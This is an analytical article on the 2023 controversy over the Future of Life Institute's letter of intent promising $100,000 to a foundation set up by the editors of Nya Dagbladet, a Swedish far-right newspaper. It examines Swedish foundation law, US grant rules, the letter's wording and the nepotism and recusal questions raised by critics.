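# The 2023 controversy over a Future of Life Institute grant offer to Nya Dagbladet

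## The institute, the newspaper and the magazine

In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US charity that works to reduce the risks from advanced artificial intelligence and nuclear war, signed a letter of intent to grant $100,000 to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation. The senior editors of Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper in Sweden, had just set up the foundation. FLI says it turned the proposal down in November 2022 and never paid any money. On 13 January 2023 the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo revealed the letter, which was signed by FLI's president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. The controversy that followed was about how a wealthy charity with eminent advisers came to promise money to such a newspaper, and whether FLI's explanations were adequate.

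The dates below come from Expo's article, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) and VICE World News, which brought the story to an international audience.

- 1 August 2022: the Nya Dagbladet Foundation holds its first meeting, in Avesta in the Swedish county of Dalarna.
- August 2022: FLI decides that it intends to fund the foundation's proposal and signs the letter of intent.
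- Early September 2022: Markus Andersson, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, tells the County Administrative Board of Dalarna (the county board), which handles the foundation's registration, that an American donor has approved $100,000.
- 20 October 2022: the county board registers the foundation.
- November 2022: FLI tells the foundation that it will make no grant. This date rests on FLI's word.
- 15 December 2022: Expo's first questions reach FLI, by FLI's dating; Expo itself writes "mid-December".
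- 18 December 2022: Anthony Aguirre, a member of FLI's board, writes to Expo that FLI has paid the foundation nothing and does not plan to.
- Late December 2022: a law firm takes over FLI's side of the correspondence. Its last message to Expo is dated 28 December.
- 13 January 2023: Expo publishes its article.
- 18 January 2023: FLI publishes its statement, with answers to eight questions.
- 19 January 2023: VICE World News reports the story with comments from Tegmark, and FLI adds a note to its statement disputing how VICE worded it.

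### The institute in 2022

Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and several others. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) gives its mission as steering transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from "extreme large-scale risks". FLI pursued this through lobbying, above all on the European Union's AI Act, and through films, contests, prizes, a podcast and grants to other organisations. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led FLI to give nuclear war a higher priority. That year it published an open letter against nuclear escalation, gave its annual award to eight people who had developed or popularised the science of nuclear winter, and invited research proposals on how a nuclear war would affect food, farming and cities.

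Tegmark was the institute's public face, especially in Sweden, his home country. Expo notes that he became "Global Swede of the Year" in 2020 and an international fellow of the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences in 2021. FLI's external advisers were mostly professors at leading universities, but they also included Elon Musk and the actor Morgan Freeman.

FLI was a small organisation that had grown quickly. Until 2021, volunteers did much of its work. According to the tax filings on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, it paid its officers and staff about $191,000 in 2021 and about $2.06 million in 2022. Its annual report for 2022 lists 19 staff, one of them a grants manager, and a board of five.

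The growth followed a single gift in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* entry values it at $665.8 million in cryptocurrency. VICE World News gives a much lower figure, $25 million for grants, but the tax filings show contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, which fits the larger sum and suggests that other donors gave little that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says that he has no role in its decisions. Musk, whose name featured heavily in coverage of the affair, gave $10 million in 2015 and $4 million in 2021, according to VICE World News, or about 2 per cent of Buterin's gift. Tegmark told VICE that Musk played no part in grant decisions and that none of Musk's money would have gone to the newspaper. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* page,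 on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, adds two institutional donors, Open Philanthropy ($1.9 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($500,000). FLI's filing for 2022 records only $21,898 in contributions.

FLI's usual annual grantmaking is harder to establish. The annual report presents a selection of five grants from 2022, which total about $3.7 million and range from $170,000 to the University of Southern California to $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, a conservation group. However, the Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record $372.7 million in "grants to charitable organizations" for the same year, without naming the recipients. Those payments and heavy investment losses reduced FLI's net assets from $537 million to under $12 million in twelve months. Such a large sum almost certainly did not come from ordinary grant applications,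 so the 2023 figure of $9.9 million is probably a better guide to FLI's usual grantmaking. The $100,000 in the letter of intent was small compared with either year's total, and smaller than any of the five grants in the annual report's selection.

Expo reports that Tegmark was one of three people on FLI's "grants team". Jones (2022) announced in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* that an external panel of 25 academics had chosen the nine winners of FLI's first AI safety fellowships from almost 100 applicants. FLI's statement lists seven steps for its grants to organisations, from receiving a proposal to paying the money, but none includes such a panel.

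### The newspaper

Markus Andersson founded Nya Dagbladet ("The New Daily") in 2012 and is its editor-in-chief and publisher. He runs the website through a company, Aeon Media, where he is also chief executive. He previously held a leading position in the National Democrats, a now-defunct far-right party. Expo (2025) reports that in 2008 he was the driving force behind a nationalist campaign, Aktion för Sverige ("Action for Sweden"). Mathilda Åkerlund, who researches the radical right's online discourse at the University of Gothenburg, described the National Democrats to Expo as "an ideologically racist organization".

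The party and the newspaper shared the doctrine of ethnopluralism, which holds that ethnic groups should live apart, each in its own territory. Expo calls the doctrine racist. Lingua Sinica, a site that studies media with links to China, reports that the newspaper describes itself as "humanist and ethnopluralist", and FLI says its own later checks found that the newspaper endorsed the term. The newspaper deleted the declaration after Expo and other media wrote about it.

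Nya Dagbladet calls itself an "independent daily newspaper". It has also run a campaign for "ethnic rights", intended to promote "a healthy population development" and vitality for the reader's own people. The foundation's declared purpose was to promote independent journalism in Sweden. It has been called the Nordic Independent Media Foundation since December 2023, and on its website it complains that a few conglomerates control almost the whole media landscape and that this harms democracy. Two articles by the newspaper's editors give a very different picture from these texts, which on their own suggest a small dissident newspaper with a grievance against big media.

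Andersson himself wrote the first, an editorial published on 27 January 2020, International Holocaust Remembrance Day. He argued that hardly anyone dared to point out the flaws in the "official story" of the Holocaust. He claimed that the figure of six million murdered Jews had a religious significance and had circulated long before the Second World War "without any basis in reality", and he accused Jews of making false allegations of mass murder. Expo, which quotes the editorial in English translation, refers to "Holocaust revisionism" and, in its later article, to scepticism about the number of victims. The second description is too mild for the passages quoted, because Andersson accused Jews of inventing the crime, not just of exaggerating the number of victims.

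Per Nordin, whom the newspaper listed as an editor until 2023, wrote the second article before the Swedish general election of September 2022. He advised nationalist voters to choose the Nordic Resistance Movement over Alternative for Sweden. Finnsiö (2024), in *Sweden*, describes Alternative for Sweden as a white nationalist party founded in 2018 by the expelled leaders of the youth wing of the Sweden Democrats, the large radical-right party in parliament. Nordin complained that Alternative for Sweden did not intend to "abolish the influence of the Jewish lobby". He praised the Nordic Resistance Movement for being serious about the survival of the Nordic peoples and about "the struggle against Jewish racism". VICE World News quotes other passages in which Nordin describes Jewish interest groups as the main force turning Western countries into multicultural societies.

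There is no real dispute that the Nordic Resistance Movement is neo-Nazi. Askanius, a media scholar who studied its online output, calls it that in *I just want to be the friendly face of national socialism* (2021). Finnsiö describes an organisation, founded in 1997, that glorifies violence, wants a revolution and believes in a worldwide Jewish conspiracy. In 2017, five years before Nordin wrote his article, Swedish courts convicted three of its members over a series of bombings in Gothenburg aimed at left-wing activists and asylum seekers, although the prosecutor did not allege that the leadership had ordered them. The United States put the group on its terrorist list in 2024, two years after the article (The Local, 2025).

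The editorial had been public for two and a half years when FLI signed the letter of intent. Expo dates the endorsement only to the "run-up" to the election, so it may have appeared shortly before or after the letter. Both articles appeared well before November 2022, when FLI says it rejected the proposal.

The rest of the newspaper's output mixes daily news with recurring far-right themes. Expo lists the myth of a deliberate "population replacement", claims that Muslims are trying to conquer Europe, and conspiracy theories about covid-19. Lingua Sinica adds articles against vaccines, promotion of alternative cancer treatments, alarm about radiation from mobile phones, and doubts about climate change. According to Expo, the newspaper also played an essential part in organising Sweden's protests against pandemic restrictions. A photograph in the 2023 article shows Andersson at one of these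 protests with Isac Boman, a fellow member of the foundation's board.

Nya Dagbladet's coverage of Russia had been favourable for several years. In September 2022, after the letter of intent had been signed, the newspaper ran an article based on a forged document attributed to the RAND Corporation, an American think tank. According to the forgery, the United States was driving the war in Ukraine in order to weaken Germany. The article became notorious because the Russian embassy in Sweden shared it. This ought to have worried an institute that hoped to educate the public about the danger of nuclear war, regardless of the newspaper's views on ethnicity.

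### The magazine and its label

Most of what outsiders know about Nya Dagbladet comes from Expo. A group that included the journalist Stieg Larsson, later famous for his crime novels, started the Expo Foundation in 1995, and Larsson edited its magazine until he died in 2004. The foundation describes itself as independent of political parties and says it does both "editorial and opinion-forming work" to defend democracy and free speech against racist, antisemitic and totalitarian tendencies. NOA Project's *Expo* profile lists a quarterly magazine, annual reports on the far right since 2009, teaching material for schools, and an archive of tens of thousands of far-right documents that Expo calls the most extensive in Scandinavia. The article on FLI appears below an appeal for donations to help Expo fight racism.

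Expo is a campaigning organisation as well as a newsroom, and some sources that appear separate are connected to it. One is Finnsiö's chapter, published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague. ICCT's *Morgan Finnsiö* page shows that he is a researcher at the Expo Foundation and a contributing editor of the magazine. The newspaper's editors regard Expo as an enemy. Andersson ended Expo's telephone call about the foundation by telling the reporter to go to hell. In 2025 The Nordic Times, an English-language sister site that does not advertise the connection, refused to answer Expo's questions and called it a "left-wing extremist intelligence group".

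A campaigner's choice of words calls for some caution, but the facts in this case are easier to trust because they rest on documents. Expo obtained the letter of intent through a public records request and showed it to VICE World News, and FLI has confirmed that it wrote the letter. The quotations from the newspaper are given with their authors and occasions. FLI had good reason to dispute them, but its statement of 18 January did not call them false. It said FLI had since learned of "even more disturbing material" than its own checks had found.

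The dispute is over what to call the newspaper. Expo's January 2023 article calls it a "pro-nazi media platform" and says that its rhetoric had become more openly antisemitic and pro-Nazi in recent years. The best ground for this description is the endorsement of the Nordic Resistance Movement, because an editor who asks readers to vote for a Nazi organisation, partly for its hostility to Jews, supports Nazis in the plain meaning of the words. The endorsement is harder to see as a single contributor's lapse because the founder and publisher had himself disputed the Holocaust in an editorial two years earlier.

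The newspaper's wider record counts against the label. It does not call itself National Socialist in any of the passages that Expo and VICE quote, it professed ethnopluralism, and much of what it publishes is routine news. In the days after Expo's article, FLI also argued that the Swedish state evidently did not share Expo's view, since it had granted the newspaper about $30,000 in press support in 2021 and had registered the foundation. This argument is weak because the money came before Nordin's endorsement, and the county board's questions to the foundation, as Expo reports them, concerned its funds and the wording of its purpose, not what the newspaper printed.

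Other writers mostly use "far-right". VICE World News uses it in its own voice and attributes "pro-Nazi" to Expo, though it later describes a drift in a "pro-Nazi direction" without attribution. Lingua Sinica prefers "nationalist" and "science-skeptic", and attributes the harsher judgement to Expo. Expo's own 2025 article calls the newspaper a far-right site and adds that it "has even publicly supported nazis". This is probably the most accurate way to divide the two terms. The newspaper as a whole is far-right, judging by its founder's career, its doctrine and its regular content. "Pro-Nazi" fairly describes the 2022 endorsement but is contestable as a label for everything else the newspaper prints.

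FLI gave the mildest description, saying that its first screening classed the newspaper as "right-of-center with an establishment-critical slant". Nothing in the newspaper's published record supports the label "right-of-center", and by January 2023 FLI no longer defended it.

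## The letter of intent and what it promised

The letter of intent became public because the newspaper's editors gave it to a Swedish county board. They were trying to register their new foundation, and the board had doubts about its funding.

### The registration in Dalarna

At the foundation's first meeting, on 1 August 2022, the editors appointed Andersson chairman. According to Expo, his company Aeon Media gave the foundation about $9,500 in starting capital. The official handling the registration application raised a few technicalities and the larger problem that $9,500 might not be enough to keep the foundation going.

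This concern comes from Swedish law's definition of a foundation (*stiftelse*). A foundation has no owners or members. It consists of property that a founder separates from their own wealth, under a signed deed, for someone to manage permanently for a particular purpose. If the property is too small to last, there is no valid foundation. Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024) gives the minimum as enough property to pursue the stated purpose for five or six years. Skatteverket's *Stiftelselagen*, a chapter on the Foundations Act from the Swedish tax agency's handbook, cites a legal commentary that ten years counts as permanent, five years probably does, and two or three years does not. Spread over five years, $9,500 comes to $1,900 a year, which would fund little journalism.

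Andersson replied in early September that the new foundation had a "big donor". He wrote that an American foundation "has approved an application of 100 000 dollars" to promote independent journalism in Sweden through the new foundation. The grant would have multiplied the new foundation's capital more than tenfold. The county board answered that it could not consider money that the donor had not yet granted, and told the editors to revise the foundation's stated purpose instead.

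The county board would have had to ignore even a much firmer promise from FLI, so the official's answer was not a judgment that the letter was too weak. Skatteverket explains that an authority must judge permanence by the property that the founder has already set aside, "without regard to" (in translation) any pledges of future contributions. It gives the example of a group that set aside 2,000 kronor, roughly $200, to run a school for about 25 children. The administrative court of appeal in Stockholm found that the sum could not secure the school's lasting operation, even with the prospect of state or municipal funding. A private donor's letter could hardly count for more than public funding.

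Two rules could explain why the official focused on the foundation's purpose. First, a foundation needs only enough capital to carry out its purpose, so a more modest purpose needs less money. Second, the purpose must be definite. Under Swedish law, it should in principle cover what the foundation wants to achieve, how it will do so and who can benefit, and a bare reference to "charity" is too vague. The purpose that Expo quotes, "To promote independent journalism in Sweden", covers only the first of these three points. Expo does not report the official's reason or the new wording.

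The editors could have avoided the question of capital by setting up a fundraising foundation, a Swedish legal form in which the founders collect money through a public appeal instead of putting in their own. According to the County Administrative Board's guide *Establishing and registering a foundation*, a new fundraising foundation does not have to report its capital when it registers. It must, however, have an authorised or approved auditor, prepare annual reports, accept full supervision and include the word *insamlingsstiftelse* in its name. The name in the letter of intent, "Stiftelsen Nya Dagbladet", lacks that word, so the editors had evidently set up an ordinary foundation, for which only money already in hand counted as capital.

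The county board registered the foundation on 20 October, 80 days after the first meeting and well within the six months that the law allows for an application. Some readers on the EA Forum assumed that the American promise had made the difference. Under *[Linkpost] FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023), one wrote that the promise "seems to have been secure enough" for the county board to register the foundation. Another wondered whether FLI had ever planned to pay, or had only pretended to in order to deceive the authority. Expo's account of the file contradicts the first reader, since the county board expressly did not count the American money. Nothing in the file supports the second reader's suspicion, but Expo's account does not refute it either, because someone at FLI who did not know the Swedish rule could have hoped that the letter would help.

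Expo found the letter in this file. Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act gives everyone the right to read documents held by public authorities, including those received from outside, unless a secrecy rule protects them. A person who asks for a document does not normally have to give a name or a reason. The letter was a private communication from an American charity to a Swedish editor, but it became a public document when the editors submitted it, so Expo could get a copy without a leak or anyone's consent. Expo had a copy by mid-December 2022, when it showed the letter to Tegmark after he had denied approving any grant in Scandinavia.

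### The text and its date

The letter's body is three sentences long. VICE World News describes it as a letter from Tegmark to Andersson, and Tegmark signed it as a professor and as FLI's president.

Tegmark confirmed in the first sentence that FLI "has approved a grant in the amount of $100,000" to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation, which was "currently under registration". He described the decision as already made and did not call it provisional or conditional. FLI later said, in January 2023, that "the final step in approving a grant" is for both parties to sign a formal contract. It never sent the foundation such a contract, so by that definition it had not approved the grant when Tegmark wrote that it had.

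The second sentence first explains that payment has been delayed because FLI, a US non-profit, is "only allowed to make grants to non-profit organizations". Tegmark then declares FLI's "intent to transfer the grant amount promptly" once the foundation "has been registered". He mentions no other condition, and since he uses registration to explain why FLI has not yet paid, a reader would naturally conclude that nothing else was preventing payment. "Promptly" strengthens this impression because it leaves little time for further investigation between registration and payment.

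The word "intent", however, is the best support in the text for FLI's view that the letter was not a commitment, because declaring an intention is weaker than making a promise. But the word applies only to the transfer of the money, while the first sentence states the approval as fact.

In the third sentence, Tegmark invites the reader to get in touch with questions. Together with the rest of the letter, this suggests that he was writing for someone other than the addressee. Andersson did not need to be told that his own foundation was being registered, or to have it described as "the Swedish foundation". The letter reads like a certificate that Andersson could show to others.

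In the letter, Tegmark mentioned no further checks, grant agreement, right to withdraw or expiry date for the offer. He also did not describe the project that FLI had agreed to support, so the letter is compatible with both sides' differing accounts of the money. Andersson told the county board that it was for independent journalism in general, whereas FLI later wrote of a media project related to its own goals.

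The letter was probably signed on 7 September 2022, although most accounts date it to August. The August date comes from FLI's statement, which says FLI told the foundation that month that it intended to make a grant. VICE also reports that FLI offered the grant in August. However, an EA Forum reader who quoted from the copy published by Expo called it the letter of 7 September. That reader was working from the document, while FLI was summarising a procedure and did not date the letter itself.

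The two dates are easy to reconcile. FLI says it often tells applicants of its intention in an informal email, but that this applicant asked for a letter. FLI could have given the news in August and written the letter a few weeks later. A September letter also fits events in Dalarna, where Andersson told the county board about his American donor early that month, in words close to the letter's.

If the later date is right, the letter came at about the time the editors had to answer the county board's doubts about their capital, which would explain why they wanted a formal letter. FLI has confirmed that the foundation asked for one, but its statement does not mention the foundation's stated reason. The later date would also shorten the time between the letter and FLI's rejection. VICE puts it at three months, but a letter on 7 September and a rejection in November would be eight to twelve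 weeks apart.

### The legal reason

US tax law is less strict than Tegmark's explanation that FLI could fund only non-profits. Charities can also make grants to other recipients, but the money must serve charitable purposes. The rules differ for the two main types of American charity, which are public charities, which typically raise money from many donors, and private foundations, which usually depend on one person, family or company.

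A public charity may give money to a foreign organisation, even one that is not itself a charity. It must keep control over how the recipient uses the money and keep records showing that the use was charitable. A private foundation faces more formal requirements. It must either establish that the foreign recipient is equivalent to an American public charity or exercise "expenditure responsibility" under the tax code. This means investigating the recipient beforehand, signing a written agreement, collecting reports on the spending and reporting the grant to the tax authority.

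FLI was most likely a public charity. Its statement uses only the phrase "nonprofit charitable organization", which covers both public charities and private foundations. The size of Buterin's gift makes the question reasonable, because a charity that depends too heavily on one donor can lose its public status. But FLI asked the general public for donations, and an EA Forum reader who had looked at its tax return called it a Form 990, whereas private foundations file a 990-PF. This is good evidence but not proof, since people sometimes call both forms a 990.

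Under either set of rules, FLI could not responsibly have sent $100,000 to Sweden based on a registration certificate alone. It would have needed a way to ensure that the foundation spent the money on charitable work. This gives some support to FLI's later claim that more steps remained after the letter, including a written agreement. It also makes the letter harder to defend as an explanation of the law, because Tegmark mentioned a restriction that the law does not contain and left out the safeguards that it does require. He may have been describing FLI's own policy, since a charity can choose to fund only non-profits to keep its paperwork simple.

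Registration was an odd test of non-profit status in any case, because a Swedish foundation can exist before the county board registers it. Skatteverket states that a foundation acquires legal capacity as soon as it exists in law, which is when the founder has separated the property and someone has agreed to manage it. Even if an authority wrongly refuses to register a foundation, its legal status stays the same, and only the ordinary courts can finally settle whether it exists. If the editors' foundation was valid, it could probably have received FLI's money in August.

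Registration also does not show that a foundation is charitable. Swedish foundations may run businesses, and the tax agency's examples include newspaper publishing, book publishing and property management. All such foundations, registered or not, are non-profit in the limited sense that they have no owners to receive a surplus, which must go to the foundation's purpose or be added to its capital. FLI was therefore wrong to write, in its first public response on the EA Forum, that the Swedish government had "certified the Foundation as charitable".

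Requiring registration before payment was still a reasonable administrative check. A foreign donor cannot easily judge whether a Swedish deed is valid, and registration at least shows that a local authority has looked at the documents. But the donor also needs to find out who the recipients are.

Under Swedish law, a foundation's purpose may not be to benefit its founder financially. If Aeon Media, the company that ran the newspaper's website, was the founder, the foundation's purpose could not lawfully have been to subsidise it. Expo reports that Aeon Media supplied the capital, but the legal founder is whoever issues the deed, who may be someone else. The letter itself contained no restriction on passing the money to the newspaper.

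### Whether the letter misled

Asked about the letter, FLI said it "was not binding or intended to be binding". FLI described it as an expression of intent based on its initial consideration of the proposal, and said it was not unusual for grantmakers to issue such statements when applicants ask for them. The binding document would have been the grant agreement, a contract of several pages that FLI sends near the end of a seven-step process. FLI rejected the proposal before reaching that step.

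FLI is probably right on the legal point. American courts do not usually enforce a promise to make a gift unless the recipient gives something in return or suffers a loss by reasonably relying on it, and Tegmark wrote of an intent to pay. FLI was also right to object to VICE's report that it had "immediately revoked" the grant agreement, since there was no agreement to revoke. FLI also explained that by "offering a grant" it means issuing a grant agreement, so by its own definition it never made an offer. This is less persuasive, because most people would consider a signed letter confirming an approved grant of $100,000 to be an offer.

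The critics' main complaint was that the letter was misleading, even if it was not binding. One EA Forum reader, writing before FLI published its full statement, argued that FLI must have done at least one of three things: approved a six-figure grant without looking at what the applicants did, approved it despite knowing of their extremist views, or made a misleading statement about its approval when it should have known that outsiders would rely on it. The reader thought FLI should not have called a grant approved if it had yet to consider whether the recipient was suitable, but did not expect the letter to list every legal or technical precondition.

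In its statement, FLI comes close to admitting the first of these. It says its initial vetting was "insufficient". It denies having known of the newspaper's extremism, and nothing in the letter or the county board's file shows otherwise. It does not directly address the charge of overstated approval. FLI expressed regret for shaking its supporters' confidence, but not for what it told the foundation in writing.

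After the statement appeared, another forum reader argued more sharply that either the letter or the statement was untrue. The reader reasoned that if FLI had always planned further checks, then it had not approved the grant and registration was not the only obstacle. Otherwise, the checks were an afterthought. The reader added that, on the letter's terms, FLI would already have paid if the foundation had been registered earlier, so only Swedish bureaucracy had kept the money from the newspaper's editors.

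A defender replied that FLI could have issued the letter and then withdrawn without anyone lying. FLI could have missed important facts when it vetted the proposal, sincerely told the foundation that it intended to make the grant, and put this in writing at the foundation's request. It could then have discovered the problem through fresh checks and withdrawn. On this view, the letter would be dishonest only if FLI had expected at the time that it might not pay. It had no reason to expect that, since most proposals presumably pass the later checks.

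This is a good answer to the accusation of lying. People often announce sincere plans while knowing that something could still stop them, and there is no evidence that Tegmark doubted the outcome when he signed. The timing also supports FLI's account of a further stage. The registration on 20 October fulfilled the letter's only condition, yet FLI had still not paid when it turned the proposal down in November, between two and six weeks later by FLI's dating. A grantmaker with nothing more to check could have sent the money in that time, although the delay could also have been an ordinary administrative one, or the foundation could have been slow to report its registration.

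The defence works less well for the letter's wording. An intention to pay can be sincere even if the statement that FLI "has approved a grant" is inaccurate. If FLI's account of its process is correct, Tegmark told the foundation that a decision was complete when an important part of it was still to come, and named one condition when there were at least two. He may have been careless, perhaps because he regarded the remaining steps as a formality, but the letter would have had the same effect on a reader.

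It is unclear how far this departs from normal practice. One forum reader recalled that a local effective altruism group had received a similar message, saying that its grant was approved and that it should now fill in some due diligence forms. The reader suggested that people used to applying for grants know that approval is not an unconditional agreement to pay. The example only partly supports FLI, because the group learned of the remaining step in the same message. A critic made the same point by describing a job offer letter that clearly stated the offer depended on a background check. Another reader, who had run nonprofits, wrote that every letter like FLI's that he had received had led to a donation, and that the foundations he knew took care not to send such clear messages before a final decision. He also asked whether FLI had ever issued a similar letter and then not paid. FLI did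 not answer this in its statement, and its remark that such letters are "not unusual" concerns other grantmakers as much as itself.

A few people's recollections cannot establish what is customary, but in each example the recipient either got the money or knew what was still missing. FLI may have told Andersson about the remaining checks by email or telephone, as one reader guessed. If so, the letter would not have misled him, though it could still have misled the people he showed it to.

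The strongest reason to fault the letter's wording is that third parties might have relied on it. An applicant who already has good news by email has little use for a formal letter unless someone else needs to see it, and Tegmark's text mentions that a registration was in progress. FLI could have foreseen that the letter might reach the authority handling that registration. One reader, otherwise unsympathetic to the would-be recipients, thought that such a letter should therefore have warned third parties that the money might never arrive.

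The county board was one such third party, and it disregarded the promise because Swedish law required it to. A bank, a landlord or a second donor, not bound by that rule, could reasonably have taken the FLI president's signature under the words "has approved a grant" as good evidence that the foundation would soon have $100,000.

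## Why the institute backed the proposal, and the president's brother

In his letter, Tegmark did not say what the foundation would do with the $100,000 or why FLI wanted to pay for it. FLI later gave a partial explanation. Many critics suspected another reason, because Expo had revealed that Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, wrote for the newspaper.

### The media project

FLI has described the proposal publicly only in brief. In his first response on the EA Forum, Tegmark called it "a media project directly related to FLI's goals". In its statement of 18 January, FLI called it a project "considered directly related" to its goals, a slightly more cautious wording that presents the connection as FLI's opinion at the time. No published copy of the proposal is known.

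FLI said it was open to the idea because it had often paid for media before, as part of its work to educate the public about AI and nuclear war. Its examples were videos by Minutephysics on superintelligence and nuclear war, videos by MinuteEarth on ozone destruction and nuclear winter, the two *Slaughterbots* films, and websites on autonomous weapons and nuclear war. It also said it welcomed proposals from news organisations in any country and across the political spectrum because it wanted to reach a broad readership.

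Each item on this list is a specific work on one of FLI's own subjects. The Nya Dagbladet Foundation's declared purpose was much wider, and its board consisted of a newspaper's editors. FLI left out a closer precedent. It gave $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation for "improved truth-finding tools", according to its 2021 tax filing as reproduced on Intellispect, a site with data on American nonprofits. FLI was therefore willing to spend heavily on news projects. Tegmark is now president of both organisations, according to Improve the News' *Max Tegmark* page.

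A grant to Swedish newspaper editors would still have been unusual for FLI. In 2021 it supported three American organisations and gave $50,000 to recipients abroad, half the sum in the letter of intent. One of the American organisations, The Future Society, received $120,000 for advocacy on the EU's AI Act, a main focus of FLI's own lobbying. A year later FLI was ready to promise $100,000 to a foundation that did not yet appear in any register.

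FLI gave only one reason specific to Nya Dagbladet, writing that it appeared to be one of few Swedish newspapers "vocally critical of stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden". The subject was topical because Sweden had applied to join NATO in May 2022. But FLI mentioned this criticism as an example of the newspaper's "establishment-critical slant" and did not say that the project was about nuclear weapons. A newspaper that wrote favourably about Russia could also oppose Western nuclear weapons for reasons that had little to do with preventing nuclear war.

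Without seeing the proposal, outsiders cannot tell who would have done the work, what the money would have bought, or whether the project concerned AI, nuclear war or something else. They also cannot check FLI's description against the broader one Andersson gave the county board. Before FLI published its statement, forum readers had asked what the project was and why FLI had not chosen a more reputable news source. FLI has answered only with its general remarks about media and its point about nuclear weapons.

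### Shapiro's links to the newspaper and to Tegmark

Per Shapiro has many years of experience in Swedish public radio and television, according to FLI. Expo found that he had written repeatedly for Nya Dagbladet over the previous few years. He also runs a podcast, Folkets radio ("The People's Radio"), which Expo says promotes conspiracy theories. Nya Dagbladet's website presented the podcast's episodes under the heading "radio reports".

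Tegmark had appeared on the podcast. VICE World News reports that his topics included why he saw Facebook's metaverse as a threat. A forum reader, who listened to what was probably one of his appearances while doing other things, described about ten minutes of Tegmark's usual warnings about AI, with some emphasis on power being concentrated in a few hands. Tegmark also said he had felt unable to discuss covid openly in some work environments. Nothing in the reader's summary concerns Nya Dagbladet.

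Tegmark had also recommended the podcast on Twitter, calling it fun and saying that listeners would hear interesting perspectives, including some "that neither he nor I necessarily share". He therefore knew that his brother gave a platform to contested opinions. It is less certain that, when FLI considered the proposal, he knew that the newspaper carried the podcast or that his brother wrote for it.

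Expo found no other connection between Tegmark and the newspaper. It asked both brothers whether this one had played any part in the promise of money. Tegmark did not reply. Shapiro told Expo that he would gladly answer questions about his journalism, but not about whether he had been involved in contacts between the newspaper and FLI: "I have no comment on that." He did not respond to VICE World News either, and no later public statement by him has been found.

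Shapiro's only known reaction to the affair comes second-hand from FLI, which said that the "recent revelations of extremism" had shocked him and that he planned no further association with the newspaper. One forum reader who had looked through the newspaper's past articles wondered what the recent revelations were. Andersson's editorial on the Holocaust, for example, was already three years old. Shapiro may not have read it, since occasional contributors do not necessarily follow everything an outlet publishes.

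### Profit and influence

In its statement, FLI asked, "Was nepotism involved?" It narrowed the question to whether the president's brother, Shapiro, would have profited from the grant, and answered no. According to FLI, Shapiro wrote for the newspaper for free, neither the newspaper nor the foundation planned to pay him, and the proposal requested no funds for him. His podcast carries no advertising, so he earned nothing when the newspaper linked to it. Tegmark told VICE World News that the grant "would not have funded my brother".

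FLI's answer is clear, and there is no evidence against it, but it rests on FLI's word. FLI had the proposal, so it knew whether the budget included Shapiro, but it could learn about his arrangements with the newspaper only from him or the editors. A forum reader suggested that FLI should have separated the facts it knew from what Shapiro had told it. FLI could also have published the budget with private details removed.

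The grant could have been a favour to Shapiro even without paying him, if he valued the audience the newspaper gave him and so wanted it to survive. One reader of *[Linkpost] FLI alleged to have offered funding to far right foundation* (2023) noticed that the newspaper was reporting the loss of its main bank account in January 2023, and speculated that Tegmark had tried to keep it afloat for his brother's sake. Another replied that FLI had promised the money several months before the alleged freeze. The first reader thought the dispute with the bank might be older, but later withdrew the original comment.

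FLI has not said whether Shapiro brought the two sides together or influenced its decision, although a forum reader asked Tegmark before the statement appeared whether his brother had been involved with the grant, the foundation or any contact between the applicants and FLI. Another reader asked how Tegmark could have been unaware of the newspaper's racist content when his brother was a writer there. Tegmark replied, "My brother never worked there", and added that the newspaper had published some of his brother's articles without paying for them. Several readers objected that an unpaid writer can know an outlet as well as a paid one. One thought that writing for free might make matters worse, since it suggested belief in the cause.

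After FLI published its statement, a reader complained that FLI had answered an accusation nobody had made, since people who write for far-right outlets usually do so from conviction, not for profit. This is a little unfair, because at least one critic had claimed that Tegmark probably promised the money "solely because of his brother and family", and the lack of any payment to Shapiro is relevant to that claim. But it does not rule out an introduction or a recommendation, so FLI was wrong to treat its answer about profit as settling the whole question of nepotism.

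### Recusal and the couple's board seats

A conflict of interest exists when someone who makes decisions for an organisation has a personal or family tie that could sway a decision, or appear to. Honest people often have such conflicts. They normally tell their colleagues about the tie and then recuse themselves, which means taking no part in evaluating, discussing or approving the matter. The colleagues may instead decide, with full knowledge of the tie, to keep them involved because their expertise is worth the risk.

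Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, recused some board members after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Should EVF consider appointing new board members*, its American branch excluded one board member from all decisions related to FTX, and its British branch excluded two. These members could keep their seats and work on other matters.

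Shapiro's work for the newspaper gave Tegmark at least an apparent conflict of interest. A policy limited to financial interests might not cover a brother's unpaid contributions. But FLI's other decision-makers had an obvious reason to want to know that the president's brother wrote for the applicants' newspaper. If Tegmark had told them and stepped aside, someone without a family tie would have had to judge the newspaper independently.

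FLI's own conflict-of-interest policy in 2022 has not come to light. Its sister organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, started that year and required directors, officers and key employees to disclose any conflicts, according to a tax filing on Siviq, a site with financial data on charities. Tegmark, his wife, Aguirre and Tallinn all held posts at the foundation, so four of FLI's five board members had agreed to its disclosure rule, though not necessarily before August.

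Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, was FLI's treasurer, and the couple held two of the five board seats. A forum reader called this bad governance for any organisation that asks the public for donations, even if it discloses the marriage in its tax filings. When another reader cited Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, as a counterexample, the critic answered that it does not ask the public for money, whereas FLI did. The person who had asked about Shapiro's involvement also asked whether, if he had been involved, Tegmark and his wife had both stepped aside. FLI did not answer this in its statement.

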